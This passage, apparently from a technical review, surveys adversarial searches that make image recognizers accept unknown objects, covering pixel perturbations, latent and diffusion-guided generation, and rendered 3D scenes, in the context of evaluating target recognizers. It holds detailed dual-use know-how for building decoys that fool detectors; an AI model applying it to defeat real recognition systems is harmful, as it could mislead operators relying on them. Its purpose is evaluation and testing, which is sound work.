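Sehwag and colleagues used 11 networks trained on three image datasets, and for each dataset they took images to perturb from five sources of unknowns. They tested two of the best detectors of the time. One was ODIN, which rescales the logits and slightly alters each image before scoring it, and the other was a classifier trained to give low confidence to synthetic unknowns. These detectors caught close to 85% of ordinary unknown images but missed up to 99.8% of the perturbed ones.

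Developers often harden a classifier by training it on perturbed images of known objects. This didn't help much against searches that started from unknown images. Against hardened networks, these searches reached their target class up to four times as often as searches that started from known images. The training had mainly protected the networks against images close to the training images.

Chen and colleagues used a far smaller perturbation budget of 1/255 and ten steps. They trained networks on traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and tested each on six sets of unknown images. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, the attack raised the false positive rate of Outlier Exposure, which trains on real examples of unknowns, by 95.5 percentage points. But the attack also perturbed the known images to make them look unknown, whereas an opponent with a decoy controls only the unknown object. Part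 of the rise may come from the known images' lower scores, which force the threshold down.

In the 2022 tests, Azizmalayeri and colleagues reported the two directions separately, using a budget of 8/255 and averaging results over eight sets of unknowns. On CIFAR-10, a vision transformer that used maximum softmax had an AUROC of 97.5% without an attack, 17.2% when the attack perturbed only the unknown images, and 0.2% when it perturbed both known and unknown images. Their main finding was that almost every earlier defense did worse than random guessing, but this is clearest when both kinds of image are perturbed. With only the unknowns perturbed, many defended detectors scored between 50% and 65%, which is still nearly useless.

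Enevoldsen and colleagues (2023) studied "false familiarity", their term for an unknown object that scores like a known one. They used a small network trained on 20 classes of TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, with the other 180 classes as unknowns. Scoring images by their maximum logit gave an AUROC of 83% on unaltered images. A single FGSM step on the unknown images, with a budget of 0.07, cut this to 12%, and an iterative search with the same budget cut it to 1%. At 1%, nearly every unknown image scores above nearly every known one.

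They also found that scores are easier to raise than to lower. One step could lift the median score of the unknown images above the 99th percentile of the original scores, but no single step could push the median score of known images below the 1st percentile. This is probably because a false acceptance requires only one high logit, while a false rejection requires all of them to be low. The experiments covered one dataset and one network, so the exact figures may differ for others, but this asymmetry should favor an opponent who wants a decoy accepted.

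### Current detectors

Newer detectors are better on ordinary unknown images but not much harder to attack. In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) ran a 40-step search against seven existing detectors on a CIFAR-10 network. The AUROC of maximum softmax was 57.8% at a perturbation budget of 2/255, 25.1% at 4/255 and 3.8% at 8/255. At 8/255, none of the seven detectors stayed above 20%.

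The paper's own method, ROSS, scores 25 noisy copies of each image and takes the median, then adds a bonus if the median is high and the scores barely vary. Its best version raised AUROC at 8/255 to 58.8%, a large improvement over the other detectors. But at the threshold that accepts 95% of known images, it still accepted 82% of the perturbed unknowns. Adding more noise to the copies also makes ROSS worse on unperturbed images. In one version, AUROC on these images fell from 91.2% at the lowest noise level to 58.8% at the highest.

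Many recent detectors are built on models such as CLIP. The survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) describes a shift from image-only detectors to detectors that use both images and text. A user enters the names of the known classes, and the model measures the similarity between an image and each name. *NegRefine* (2025) explains that a method called MCM applies softmax to these similarities and takes the highest value as the acceptance score. Another method, NegLabel, also compares the image with a list of words for things outside the known classes.

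CLIP is vulnerable to adversarial search despite its broad knowledge. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) used CLIP to separate known images (CIFAR-100) from unknown ones (CIFAR-10). AUROC fell from 94.7% to under 10% when a search changed each pixel of the unknown images by at most one gray level. CLIP was the least robust method in the study, though the test perturbed only 128 images. In the Air Force experiments, an MCM detector separated ordinary known and unknown images with an AUROC above 95%, but almost all the images grown from noise passed its threshold for known images.

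More recent tests of CLIP mostly measure whether it gives the right label. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that undefended CLIP averaged 61.4% accuracy across eight datasets, and 0.0% on each after a 100-step search at 4/255. This doesn't measure false acceptance directly, but MCM computes its score from the same similarities that determine the label, so a search that controls the label can probably control the score too.

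### Training on perturbed unknowns

Developers can run the search during training and teach the network to give low confidence to whatever it finds. Hein and colleagues did this with noise images, in a method called ACET (adversarial confidence enhanced training). In the version that Augustin and colleagues describe, training minimizes

average loss on known images + λ · average over unknown images of [ max over z within ε of x of L(uniform, p(z)) ]

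The loss L(uniform, p(z)) is small when the network spreads its probability evenly over the known classes. For each unknown image x in the training set, an inner search finds the nearby image z with the least even probabilities, and training then makes them more even. The weight λ sets how much this loss counts.

ATOM, a later method, also perturbs the training unknowns, and focuses on those that are hardest for the current network. RATIO, from Augustin and colleagues, perturbs the known images as well, so that the network learns to give them the same labels after perturbation. ALOE, from Chen and colleagues, has the same objective as RATIO but limits the change to each pixel, whereas RATIO limits the total change.

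The table gives AUROC on CIFAR-10 before and after a search that perturbed only the unknown images. A total change of 1.0, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes, is about 4.6 gray levels per value if spread evenly over a CIFAR image.

| Training | Budget | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, unknowns perturbed | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.0 in total | 94.2% | 1.6% | Augustin and colleagues |
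| ACET | 1.0 in total | 94.7% | 81.9% | Augustin and colleagues |
| RATIO | 1.0 in total | 95.0% | 84.3% | Augustin and colleagues |
| ALOE | 8/255 per pixel | 84.3% | 53.8% | Azizmalayeri and colleagues |
| ATOM | 8/255 per pixel | 98.3% | 44.7% | Azizmalayeri and colleagues |
| ATD | 8/255 per pixel | 94.3% | 86.2% | Azizmalayeri and colleagues |

Chen and colleagues reported that ALOE improved AUROC by up to 58.4 percentage points, but it did little better than chance when Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained it for the larger budget and used a stronger attack on its rejection score. ATOM's result depends heavily on the known classes. With CIFAR-100 in place of CIFAR-10 as the known classes, its AUROC was 72.8% when the attack perturbed only the unknown images. With either dataset, its performance collapsed when the attack perturbed the known images, which were not perturbed during its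 training.

The figures for RATIO deserve more trust, because Augustin and colleagues used a strong attack from the start. It combined the Square Attack with three white-box methods, each run for 100 steps with five restarts. But ALOE has the same objective as RATIO, so the different budgets and attacks probably explain much of the gap between them in the table. RATIO was also much weaker with 100 known classes, where its AUROC under attack was about 55%. Li and colleagues later reported that ACET's false positive rate, averaged over clean and attacked images, was more than 60% on CIFAR-10 and more than 80% on CIFAR-100.

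The version of RATIO in the table lowered ordinary classification accuracy from 96.2% to 93.5% on CIFAR-10, and from 81.5% to 74.4% on CIFAR-100. The training also needs a large collection of unknown images to perturb. Researchers have tried related training on radar images. A few methods, such as GOOD and ProoD, replace the inner search with a certificate.

### How evaluations overstate robustness

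Many defenses have looked strong only because the attack was weak, and the simplest cause of a weak attack is too few steps. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024) reports that GEN, an entropy-based detector, had an AUROC of 73.3% under FGSM and 0.2% under PGD on an ImageNet network. Sehwag and colleagues describe a similar case, in which the extra robustness of a defense called Adversarial Logit Pairing almost vanished when other researchers ran PGD for more steps. *RODEO* (2025) used a much more thorough test, with 1,000-step PGD, a standard ensemble of attacks called AutoAttack, and an adaptive version of that ensemble.

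More steps don't help if the gradient is hidden. Suppose a recognizer rounds every pixel to one of eight gray levels before it scores the image. Almost any tiny change leaves the score the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD stays where it started. The false acceptances still exist, and a query search that makes larger changes may find them. Training can go wrong in the same way. Augustin and colleagues couldn't train a good ACET model with a larger network because the inner attack seemed to stop working partway through.

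A white-box search has more information than one that relies on transferred images or queries, so it may be faulty if it succeeds less often. It may also be faulty if its success doesn't rise with the perturbation budget, or doesn't approach 100% when the budget is large enough to replace the whole image. If the recognizer adds random noise, the search should average the gradient over many draws of the noise, a technique called expectation over transformation.

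The result for ROSS shows how hard it is to be sure that an attack is the strongest available. Stoica and colleagues aimed their main attack at the underlying score rather than at ROSS. When they attacked ROSS directly with averaged gradients, at a budget of 4/255, its AUROC was about three points higher than under the simpler attack. They argue that the simpler gradients are more precise at this noise level and that ROSS does not hide its gradient. Even so, an attacker who knows the defense can use the simpler attack, so the averaged attack was evidently not the best available. A better one might lower the figures further.

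Some evaluations assume an attacker who doesn't know about the defense. *FPT-Noise* (2025) adds corrective noise to images before CLIP processes them, and reports an average accuracy gain of 52 percentage points under a 1/255 attack. The attackers in that test knew CLIP's weights but not that the noise step existed. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) tests a similar defense more rigorously by adding an attack that runs through the whole pipeline, including the defense.

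The mistake most likely to mislead a buyer is attacking the classifier but not the detector, and it persists in current work. In *TriScore*, Gursoy and Mansard (2026) compare their detector with 15 others on four ImageNet networks, under ten attacks designed to change the classifier's decision. They acknowledge that the attacks do not target the detector. TriScore has the best AUROC in 27 of the 40 combinations of attack and network, but the test images are altered versions of known objects, so the result provides little evidence about whether a search could raise the score of an unknown object.

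The mistake sometimes shows in the published numbers. Li and colleagues tested their detector under five attacks that other researchers had developed mainly to change labels. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, the detector's AUROC was 87.3% without an attack and 88.1% under PGD. Under FAB, another of the five attacks, ATD had the same AUROC and false positive rate to two decimal places as it had without an attack. A search that worked against the rejection score would have made these figures worse. A buyer who sees a score under attack that equals or beats the clean score should ask the supplier what the attack maximized.

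AUROC can stay nearly the same even when an attack succeeds. When Enevoldsen and colleagues raised the scores of known and unknown images together, the ranking between them changed little, and so AUROC did too. But a recognizer with a fixed threshold accepts every unknown image that scores above it, even if the known images score higher. Testers should therefore also count the perturbed unknown images that the recognizer accepts.

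### The objection from real sensors

In the field, nobody can adjust 10,000 pixels independently. The image of an ambulance depends on its paint, the light, the distance and the camera's noise, and variation in any of these would probably erase a pattern of five-gray-level changes. One could therefore argue that a false acceptance found by PGD is a laboratory artifact that a buyer should ignore.

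The objection is right about the threat. A search success rate of 99% at 8/255 does not mean that 99% of ambulances will be accepted as known, or even that any will. The search is still useful because it measures how steeply the score rises around a real unknown object. If a change of five gray levels can raise the ambulance's score from 0.27 to 0.95, its rejection is fragile, and the score of one photograph is weak evidence about the score of the next. Dust, shadow and a new viewing angle change many pixels together, often by far more than five gray levels. These changes don't follow the gradient, but they don't cancel out like random noise either, so their effect could lie anywhere between the 0.04 and 4 in the linear example.

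It is still unclear whether steepness predicts failures in the field, and the evidence from small random changes is mixed. Stoica and colleagues expected scores to be less stable around unknown images than around known ones. This was true on CIFAR-10, where instability alone separated the two with an AUROC of 70%. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the AUROC was 34% and 38%, which means that scores were generally less stable around the known images. Random noise is a much weaker test than PGD, but the reversal suggests that measuring local behavior around a few unknown objects can't replace testing how the recognizer responds to real variation.

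Requiring robustness to pixel changes can also make a recognizer worse at rejecting ordinary unknown objects. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Azizmalayeri and colleagues, with maximum softmax as the score, a network trained only on perturbed known images had an AUROC of 73.5% on ordinary unknowns, compared with 97.5% for the undefended vision transformer. The two networks also differ in design, so training doesn't explain the whole gap, but a buyer who set a strict pixel-attack requirement might end up with a system that accepts more real ambulances as known.

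The most informative result is probably the smallest perturbation budget at which the search succeeds for each unknown object, with the threshold fixed in advance. If the recognizer accepts a bulldozer only at 12/255 but an ambulance at 1/255, testers know to photograph the ambulance next, in different light and from other angles.

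## Sampling and steering generative models

A generative model, which learns from a large set of images how to make new ones, can produce an image of an armored ambulance with a longer hull or a crane on its roof. A pixel search that starts from a photograph of the ambulance can only return the same ambulance with altered pixels. Testers can therefore use a generative model to look for false acceptances among objects that nobody has photographed.

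### From a latent vector or a prompt to an image

A generator G turns a list of numbers z, called a latent vector, into an image G(z). Small changes to z can alter the pose, color or style of the whole object. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) compares three common designs. A variational autoencoder has an encoder that compresses an image into a latent vector and a decoder that rebuilds the image from it. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network learns to tell generated images from real ones while the generator learns to fool it. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, so it can start from pure noise and remove a little at a time until an image appears.

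Stable Diffusion, a widely used diffusion model, also takes a text prompt. A text encoder turns a phrase such as "a photo of an armored ambulance" into vectors, which influence every denoising step. The same prompt produces a different ambulance from each sample of starting noise. A search can vary the noise, the prompt or the vectors.

Almost any large random change to an image's pixels produces static. A generator's outputs fill only a small part of pixel space, close to the kind of images in its training data, and a search over its latent vector z can't leave that part. Neal, Olson and colleagues (2018), in *Open Set Learning with Counterfactual Images*, argue that a latent search can therefore move outside every known class and still return plausible images. However, extreme latent vectors can decode into nonsense, so Maryam and colleagues keep each latent number within the range that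 occurred during the generator's training. They also had 364 people assess the images. Autoencoders were good enough for handwritten digits, but on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, diffusion models produced up to 80% more valid images that kept their intended label.

### Sampling and filtering

The simplest procedure is to generate many images of unknown objects, run the recognizer on them, and send those that score at least t to the validity check. This requires no gradients, and the search can't distort the images because the recognizer doesn't influence how the generator makes them.

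The drawback is that rare failures take many images to find. If the recognizer accepts one generated unknown in 5,000, a tester needs about 15,000 images for a 95% chance of finding at least one that it accepts. The measured acceptance rate also applies only to the generator and prompts used, and may be very different from the rate in the operational distribution.

### Optimizing the latent vector

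A more efficient search uses the acceptance score to decide which image to make next:

maximize s(G(z)) − λ · ‖z − z_0‖² over z

Here z_0 is the latent vector of a starting image of an unknown object, such as the ambulance. The second term is the penalty for implausibility. It grows as the search moves away from z_0, and λ sets how much the score must rise to justify the move.

1. Encode a photograph of the ambulance to get z_0, or draw a random vector and confirm that its image shows an unknown object.
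2. Decode the current vector into an image and run the recognizer on it.
3. Compute the gradient of the objective through both the recognizer and the generator, and move z a small step in the direction that raises it.
4. Return any latent number that has left its allowed range to the nearest limit.
5. Repeat until the score reaches the threshold or the query budget runs out.

Black-box testers can use a genetic algorithm instead of the gradient. Maryam and colleagues use one to generate images that a classifier mislabels. They start with a set of slightly different latent vectors and keep the ones whose images do best on this objective. They splice pairs of these together at a random point and add random noise to the results. If the best result stops improving, they double the noise. The same algorithm works with an acceptance score as the objective.

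### Faces that pass as airplanes

*Fooling machine learning models* (Hu and Pang, 2025), from the University of Luxembourg, reports the most direct experiment on latent search. Hu and Pang took GANs that generate human or cartoon faces and searched for faces that a recognizer would assign to a chosen class, such as "airplane". They trained WideResNet and DenseNet recognizers on CIFAR-10 and on 43 classes of German traffic signs. Their basic objective minimized the cross-entropy between the recognizer's output and the target class, which maximizes the probability of that class. It had no plausibility term, so only the generator kept the images looking like faces.

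The white-box version used gradient descent for up to 5,000 steps. The black-box version used Powell's method, which searches latent space one direction at a time and needs only the recognizer's output scores. This version was limited to 25,000 queries per image. Both versions stopped at the first success.

Against recognizers with no rejection rule, the white-box search reached the target class in 97% to 100% of attempts, averaged over classes, and the black-box search in 62% to 97%. Hu and Pang then added three defenses described earlier, ODIN, Outlier Exposure and ATOM, and set each threshold to accept 95% of known images. An attempt now succeeded only if the face passed the threshold and received the chosen label. The ranges below cover both networks, both sets of known classes and both face generators.

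| Defense | Ordinary unknowns accepted | White-box success | Black-box success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 8.5% to 55% | 69% to 96% | 10% to 59% |
| Outlier Exposure | 0.002% to 0.23% | 13% to 73% | 1% to 75% |
| ATOM | 0.01% to 0.10% | 55% to 86% | 0.2% to 34% |

ATOM accepted at most one ordinary unknown image in a thousand, yet more than half the time the white-box search found an unknown image that it accepted. Faces are far unknowns for a classifier of vehicles, animals or traffic signs, so a detector should have rejected them easily. The holdout score was almost no use for predicting what a search could find.

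The success rates are less reliable. On CIFAR-10 with cartoon faces, the black-box search beat Outlier Exposure on WideResNet in 63% of attempts, while the white-box search did so in only 13%, so the white-box search must have been getting stuck. Replacing plain gradient descent with Adam, an optimizer that adapts its step sizes, raised white-box success against Outlier Exposure from 27% to 49% in one setting, and against ATOM from 86% to 99%.

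The choice of objective mattered even more. Against ATOM, the cross-entropy objective succeeded in 16% of attempts, while objectives that matched the recognizer's whole output to its output for a real image of the target class succeeded in 86% to 93%, depending on how they measured the difference. Matching the whole output probably works better because it also copies whatever the detector uses to recognize a known object.

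Hu and Pang made only ten attempts per class, so one success changes a class's rate by ten percentage points. For a class with no successes in ten attempts, the true rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. Success rates also differ widely between classes, which the averages don't show. The black-box search against the undefended DenseNet succeeded every time for some traffic signs and only once in ten attempts for others. A buyer should ask for the rate for each class, since an opponent can choose the weakest one.

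The study also compared latent search with pixel searches that started from face images and had a perturbation budget of 8/255. With white-box access, the better pixel searches did nearly as well as latent search. Without it, latent search reached the chosen traffic sign in about 90% of attempts, and the best pixel search in 27%. The comparison favors latent search because it had no perturbation budget and could use the recognizer's scores, while three of the four black-box pixel methods use only the predicted label.

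### Guiding the denoising steps

A diffusion model offers many chances to steer, because it builds an image over dozens or hundreds of steps. Collins, French and colleagues (2025), in *NatADiff*, describe guidance that pushes an image toward a chosen label. With an acceptance score in place of the label's log-probability, the direction of each step becomes

∇ log p(x_t) + w · ∇ s(x̂_0)

Here x_t is the noisy image at step t, and x̂_0 is the model's current estimate of the finished image. The first term, the plausibility term, comes from the denoising network and points toward images that are likely under the diffusion model. The second term points toward higher acceptance scores, and w sets its strength.

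1. Start from random noise and a prompt for an unknown object.
2. Let the denoising network predict the noise in x_t, and subtract it to get x̂_0. Recognizers usually haven't trained on noisy images, so their scores for x̂_0 are more useful than their scores for x_t.
3. Compute the gradient of the acceptance score with respect to x_t.
4. Take the normal denoising step, shifted in the direction of that gradient.
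5. Repeat until no noise is left, then score the finished image.

This procedure draws images roughly in proportion to p(x) · exp(w · s(x)). Suppose the generator draws ordinary ambulances 10,000 times as often as a strange variant, and the variant's acceptance score, measured as a logit, is 4 points higher. With w = 1, ordinary ambulances are still about 180 times as common as the variant. With w = 3, the variant is about 16 times as common as ordinary ambulances. Real samplers only approximate these proportions, but the example shows why a large enough w can outweigh any finite degree of implausibility.

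Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted False Positive Synthesis via Detector-guided Adversarial Diffusion Attacker*, measured this tradeoff on a medical problem similar to target recognition. Their detector detects polyps in colon images, and they wanted to generate images of harmless tissue that it would report as a polyp. At each denoising step, they added a small change that raised the detector's confidence inside a chosen box, and they took the rest of the picture from a real image. FID, the third column below, measures how much the generated images as a group differ from real ones, so lower is better.

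| Guidance step size | Images that caused a false detection | FID |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 17.7% | 4.6 |
| 0.002 | 68.1% | 6.0 |
| 0.003 | 88.5% | 8.2 |
| 0.004 | 92.4% | 9.6 |
| 0.005 | 95.1% | 10.8 |

A supplier could report any success rate from 18% to 95% for the same detector by changing the guidance strength. Testers should therefore report the whole curve of success rate against guidance strength, or fix the strength before they see any results. The images that fooled the detector showed folds, round openings and bright reflections, which occur in real colons. Ordinary pixel attacks on the same images produced only faint noise.

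### Generators built to supply training unknowns

Researchers first built many of these generators to make unknowns for training. They can be useful for testing, but most need some changes.

Neal and colleagues start from a real image x of a known class, encode it as E(x), and look for a nearby latent vector that the classifier no longer recognizes:

minimize ‖z − E(x)‖² + log(1 + exp(f_1) + … + exp(f_K)) over z

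The f's are the classifier's logits for G(z), so the second term falls as all the known classes become less likely. Neal and colleagues call the results counterfactual images and train a new classifier with them as an extra "unknown" class. Its AUROC was only slightly higher than that of a softmax threshold, at 69.9% versus 67.7% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% versus 88.6% on house numbers.

These images are a poor test of the classifier that helped generate them, because the search selected them for their low scores. A tester would have to start from an unknown object and reverse the sign of the second term. The generator would also need different training data, since Neal and colleagues trained theirs only on known classes.

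*OpenGAN* (Kong and Ramanan, 2021) trains a generator to make unknowns that a second network, the discriminator, accepts as known, while the discriminator learns to reject them. A test of a target recognizer needs inputs of this kind. Kong and Ramanan point out that a perfect generator would produce realistic images of the known classes, which would make the discriminator useless. They avoid this by saving many versions of the discriminator and choosing the one that does best on a set of real unknowns.

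OpenGAN's best version generates feature vectors, the numbers a classifier computes just before its last layer, instead of images. On TinyImageNet it reached an AUROC of 90.7%, against 79.5% for the version that generates pixels. But the pixel version may be more useful for acceptance testing, because an expert can't look at a feature vector and tell whether it shows an ambulance, or whether any object could produce it.

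*Dream the Impossible* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2023) presents Dream-OOD, a method that produces photo-like images with Stable Diffusion. It first trains an image encoder to place pictures of a class near the vector for the class's name. It then picks training images that lie far from their neighbors, adds random noise to their vectors, and keeps the results that lie farthest from the known data. It puts each new vector in the prompt where the class name would go. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, training on the resulting pictures gave an average false acceptance rate of 38.8%, compared with 48.1% for a plain softmax threshold.

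Testers could use Dream-OOD for sampling and filtering, but they can't assume that its images show unknown objects. *GOOD* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that a small change to the vector can change the picture unpredictably. Some of Dream-OOD's images remain indistinguishable from the known class. *BOOD* (2025) keeps Dream-OOD's last step but chooses vectors near the boundary of the known classes. *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) instead repaints a known image several times, using an out-of-distribution score to keep the result near the boundary.

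Gao and colleagues guide the denoising steps directly, using one form of guidance that lowers the classifier's overall response and another that increases the distance from the features of training images. Small steps gave images close to the known classes, and large ones changed the style and content much more visibly. A test would reverse the guidance so that it raises the acceptance score. It should also change the prompt, because Gao and colleagues use the names of known classes as prompts, and reversing the guidance with the prompt "tank" would just produce a more typical tank.

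### From generated images to real photographs

The strongest recent search for false acceptances is probably the one by Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, because it ends with real photographs. They tested vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, by looking for images in which a model reports an object that isn't there. The search adjusts the vectors that condition a one-step diffusion model so as to

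minimize −log p("yes") − log(1 − p_det)

The first term falls as the model becomes more confident that the image contains a particular object, such as a leopard. In the second, p_det is a separate object detector's confidence that a leopard is present, so this term penalizes generating one. Augustin and colleagues then searched billions of web images for photographs similar to each generated image, and kept those that also fooled the model without triggering the detector.

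They ran this for 380 kinds of object. For PaliGemma, one of the three models they attacked, the method found about 222,000 real images, compared with 99,000 using text written by a language model. The text searches mostly found obvious associations, such as fireboats for "water cannon". The optimized images led to stranger ones, including beads that PaliGemma identified as a leopard and cartoon frogs that another model identified as a dam. Testers listing lookalikes would be unlikely to think of either.

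When an object was absent, a newer version of PaliGemma correctly said so 97% of the time on an older benchmark, but 41% of the time on one built from photographs that had fooled several models. These models are now dated and none is a target recognizer, so the exact rates matter less than the method. The photographs that optimization found for PaliGemma fooled other models at rates from 10% to 49%, so a buyer can't reuse one system's failures as a complete test of another.

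### When the search draws a real target

To keep their search from producing real polyps, Zhou and colleagues trained the generator while ignoring errors inside the boxes that marked polyps, so it learned to draw only the surrounding tissue. Without this step, the generator sometimes drew real polyps. Adding those images to the training data as harmless tissue lowered one detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.941 to 0.931. With the step, the score rose to 0.969.

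A tester who trains a generator can leave out the known vehicles in the same way. This is harder with Stable Diffusion, whose training set of about five billion captioned images almost certainly contains tanks. The tester can instead use a penalty from a separate detector, as in *DASH*. But that detector may share the recognizer's mistakes, and the penalty would then steer the search away from the failures the tester wants to find. Augustin and colleagues set their detector to flag an object even at very low confidence, and acknowledge that this discards some true failures.

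Both methods still need blind expert labels. Augustin and colleagues checked 3,800 of the photographs found for PaliGemma. Of these, 5.2% did contain the object and another 7.8% were ambiguous, so between 87% and 95% were real errors. For generated vehicles, the experts should judge guided and unguided images mixed together. If they call 3% of the unguided "ambulances" personnel carriers but 30% of the guided ones, the guidance is causing the generator to produce images of personnel carriers.

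This check matters most for good recognizers. Riccio and Tonella found in earlier work that images generated to cause errors were more likely to be invalid when the system under test was high-quality. A search against a strong recognizer has fewer real errors to find, so a larger share of its apparent successes are invalid images. Therefore, if a buyer compares two suppliers by raw search success rates, the better system will look worse than it should.

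### Objects that the generator can't draw

A generator can recombine what it has learned, but it is unlikely to produce an object unlike anything in its training data. For example, a search over a face GAN will not return an ambulance. A large diffusion model can produce a far wider range of objects, but its training data may include few images of a rare engineering vehicle, and probably fewer from a thermal camera or radar. A search may therefore find no failures because its generator could not produce the inputs that cause them.

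The choice of generator can greatly affect how often the search succeeds. In Hu and Pang's white-box attacks on a WideResNet with Outlier Exposure on CIFAR-10, 44% of attempts succeeded with human faces, 27% with churches and 13% with cartoon faces. None of these figures measures the recognizer's weakness to unknown objects in general.

Testers can check which unknown objects the generator is able to depict by using photographs of unknown objects that it never trained on. For each photograph, they search for the latent vector that produces the closest image, then ask experts whether this reconstruction shows the same object. They should also compare the recognizer's scores for the two images. If the reconstruction of a mine-clearing vehicle shows an ordinary bulldozer, the search hasn't covered mine-clearing vehicles, and the report should list them as untested. Training the generator further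 on photographs of such vehicles, or repeating the search with a second generator, may cover some of the missing objects.

### Artefacts

Generated images contain flaws that no camera would produce, such as smeared textures or faint patterns from the decoder. The recognizer may be responding to these flaws rather than the object. Guidance can make this worse, because adding a faint pixel pattern is often the easiest way to raise the recognizer's score.

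Collins and colleagues compared images generated from the same starting point with and without ordinary guidance, and found that the difference was often just a small pixel perturbation. The guided images fooled ResNet-50, the network that guided them, 99.6% of the time when the target class was random, but fooled eight other networks only 26% to 35% of the time. Their method averages the recognizer's outputs over several transformed copies of the image at each step, so patterns that a small crop or rotation would destroy have little effect. It also steers toward a prompt that names both the true class and the target. The method fooled the other networks more often, between 37% and 60% of the time. However, a search for unknowns can't safely use the combined prompt, because prompting for "an ambulance and a personnel carrier" would include a carrier in the requested image.

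An image that fools other networks may still do so because of artefacts, since every network may misclassify a badly damaged image. When Collins and colleagues used a large vision transformer for guidance with random targets, the images fooled the other networks 66% to 74% of the time, the best transfer in the study. These images also had the worst quality scores, and the researchers concluded that visible artefacts had inflated the success rate.

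The most useful control is a set of unguided images from the same generator, made with the same prompts and starting noise. The main comparison in *NatADiff* instead uses real photographs as its "clean" images, so it can't show how many errors the generator would have caused without guidance. The networks mislabeled 3% to 11% of those photographs.

A tester might generate 1,000 images of ambulances without guidance and find that the recognizer accepts 50. With guidance, it accepts 400 of the 1,000 made from the same noise. Blinded experts say that 100 of those 400 show personnel carriers, which leaves 300 valid finds. After a slight blur and a small crop, the recognizer accepts only 90 of the 300. The other 210 probably depend on fine pixel patterns, so the 90 are better candidates for a field trial. The tester also needs to run the recognizer on real photographs of ambulances. If it accepts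 only 1% of those, flaws in the generator may explain most of the 50 unguided acceptances.

When an image combines a generated object with a real background, the recognizer may react to the edge of the inserted patch, so testers need one more control. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) tests for this by inserting plain white and gray ovals, and patterned frames with nothing inside. If a detector reports an object, it must be responding to the edge. For a target recognizer, testers can insert a patch of generated empty ground at the same place and size as the ambulance. If the empty patch raises the acceptance score as much as the ambulance does, they should discard the find.

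## Searching over object shape, pose and sensor conditions

A picture generated to show an ambulance may instead show a personnel carrier, and it takes an expert to notice. Testers can avoid this problem by starting from a three-dimensional model of the ambulance. A renderer, the kind of program that draws video game scenes, uses the model and a list of settings to compute what a camera would see. A simulator can add haze, blur and sensor noise, or replace the camera with a thermal imager or a radar. The search changes the settings, and the tester always knows which object is in the scene.

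If φ stands for the settings and R(φ) for the resulting image, the search tries to

maximize s(R(φ)) over all allowed φ

The search can vary the object's shape and surface, the viewing angle and range, the lighting, the background, and the camera's exposure and noise. Most of these changes don't affect what the object is, but unrestricted changes to its shape may turn an ambulance into a personnel carrier. Testers should therefore limit shape changes in advance and have experts check the results. They also need to exclude impossible scenes, such as a vehicle hovering above the road.

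### Gradients through a renderer

White-box testers can run the same kind of gradient search as with a latent vector, using a renderer in place of the generator. At each step, they compute how much each pixel affects the acceptance score and how much each renderer setting affects each pixel. For each setting, they multiply these two effects at each pixel and add up the products. The sum is the setting's effect on the score, so they know which way to move the setting before rendering again.

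An ordinary renderer makes it difficult to compute how a setting affects a pixel, because it colors each pixel according to whichever surface covers it. When the ambulance moves slightly, a pixel at its edge either stays the same or switches abruptly to the background color, so the gradient there is zero or undefined. A differentiable renderer blends the colors so that the image changes smoothly. This lowers image quality, but one backward pass computes the effect of every setting, whether there are six or 15,000.

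Testers who keep the ordinary renderer can estimate the gradient from pairs of scores, as in a black-box pixel search. This method, finite differences, takes two renders per setting at each step. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) used it to find poses in which a classifier mislabels everyday objects. The paper described a pose with nine numbers, three for position and two for each of three rotation angles, so a search of 100 steps takes 1,800 renders. The method is far too slow for free-form shape changes, because a 3D model with 5,000 corner points has 15,000 coordinates and would need 30,000 renders for a single step.

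In one comparison, finite differences reached a chosen wrong label in a median of 92% of attempts, random search in 78% and a differentiable renderer in 32%. The differentiable renderer's gradients were noisy, and its setup differed slightly from the others, so its figure isn't strictly comparable. Random search also had an advantage, because the target labels were the wrong ones an earlier random search had found most often. Still, a tester with only six settings to vary should probably try random search before more complex methods.

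### Searching with scores alone

Black-box testers can use an evolutionary algorithm, which needs only the recognizer's scores. For example, they can adapt the genetic algorithm for latent vectors by replacing the latent numbers with scene settings. With 50 scenes per round, 40 rounds take 2,000 renders. The algorithm can handle settings with no natural order, such as road, sand or snow. Because it follows several promising scenes at once, it is less likely than a hill climb from a single scene to get stuck at a low local maximum.

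Two thousand renders may be too many if each simulation takes hours. Bayesian optimization uses fewer by fitting a surrogate model, a fast statistical approximation of the score, to the scenes tested so far. The surrogate is usually a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar settings give similar scores. For each untested scene, it predicts a score μ with an uncertainty σ, which is larger for scenes unlike any already tested.

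An acquisition rule then picks the next scene, such as the one with the largest μ + 2σ. Suppose the model predicts 0.70 for one scene with an uncertainty of 0.02, and 0.55 for another with an uncertainty of 0.15. The rule gives them 0.74 and 0.85, so the search tests the second scene despite its lower predicted score. It then refits the model with the new result and picks again. *A Multi-output Gaussian Process Regression with Negative Transfer Mitigation* (2025) describes such sequential sampling as one of the main ways to find informative tests for teams of drones.

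The model itself needs much more computation as results accumulate. *Performance Boundary Identification for the Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2019) notes that the computation for a standard Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of tests, so ten times as many tests take about 1,000 times as much.

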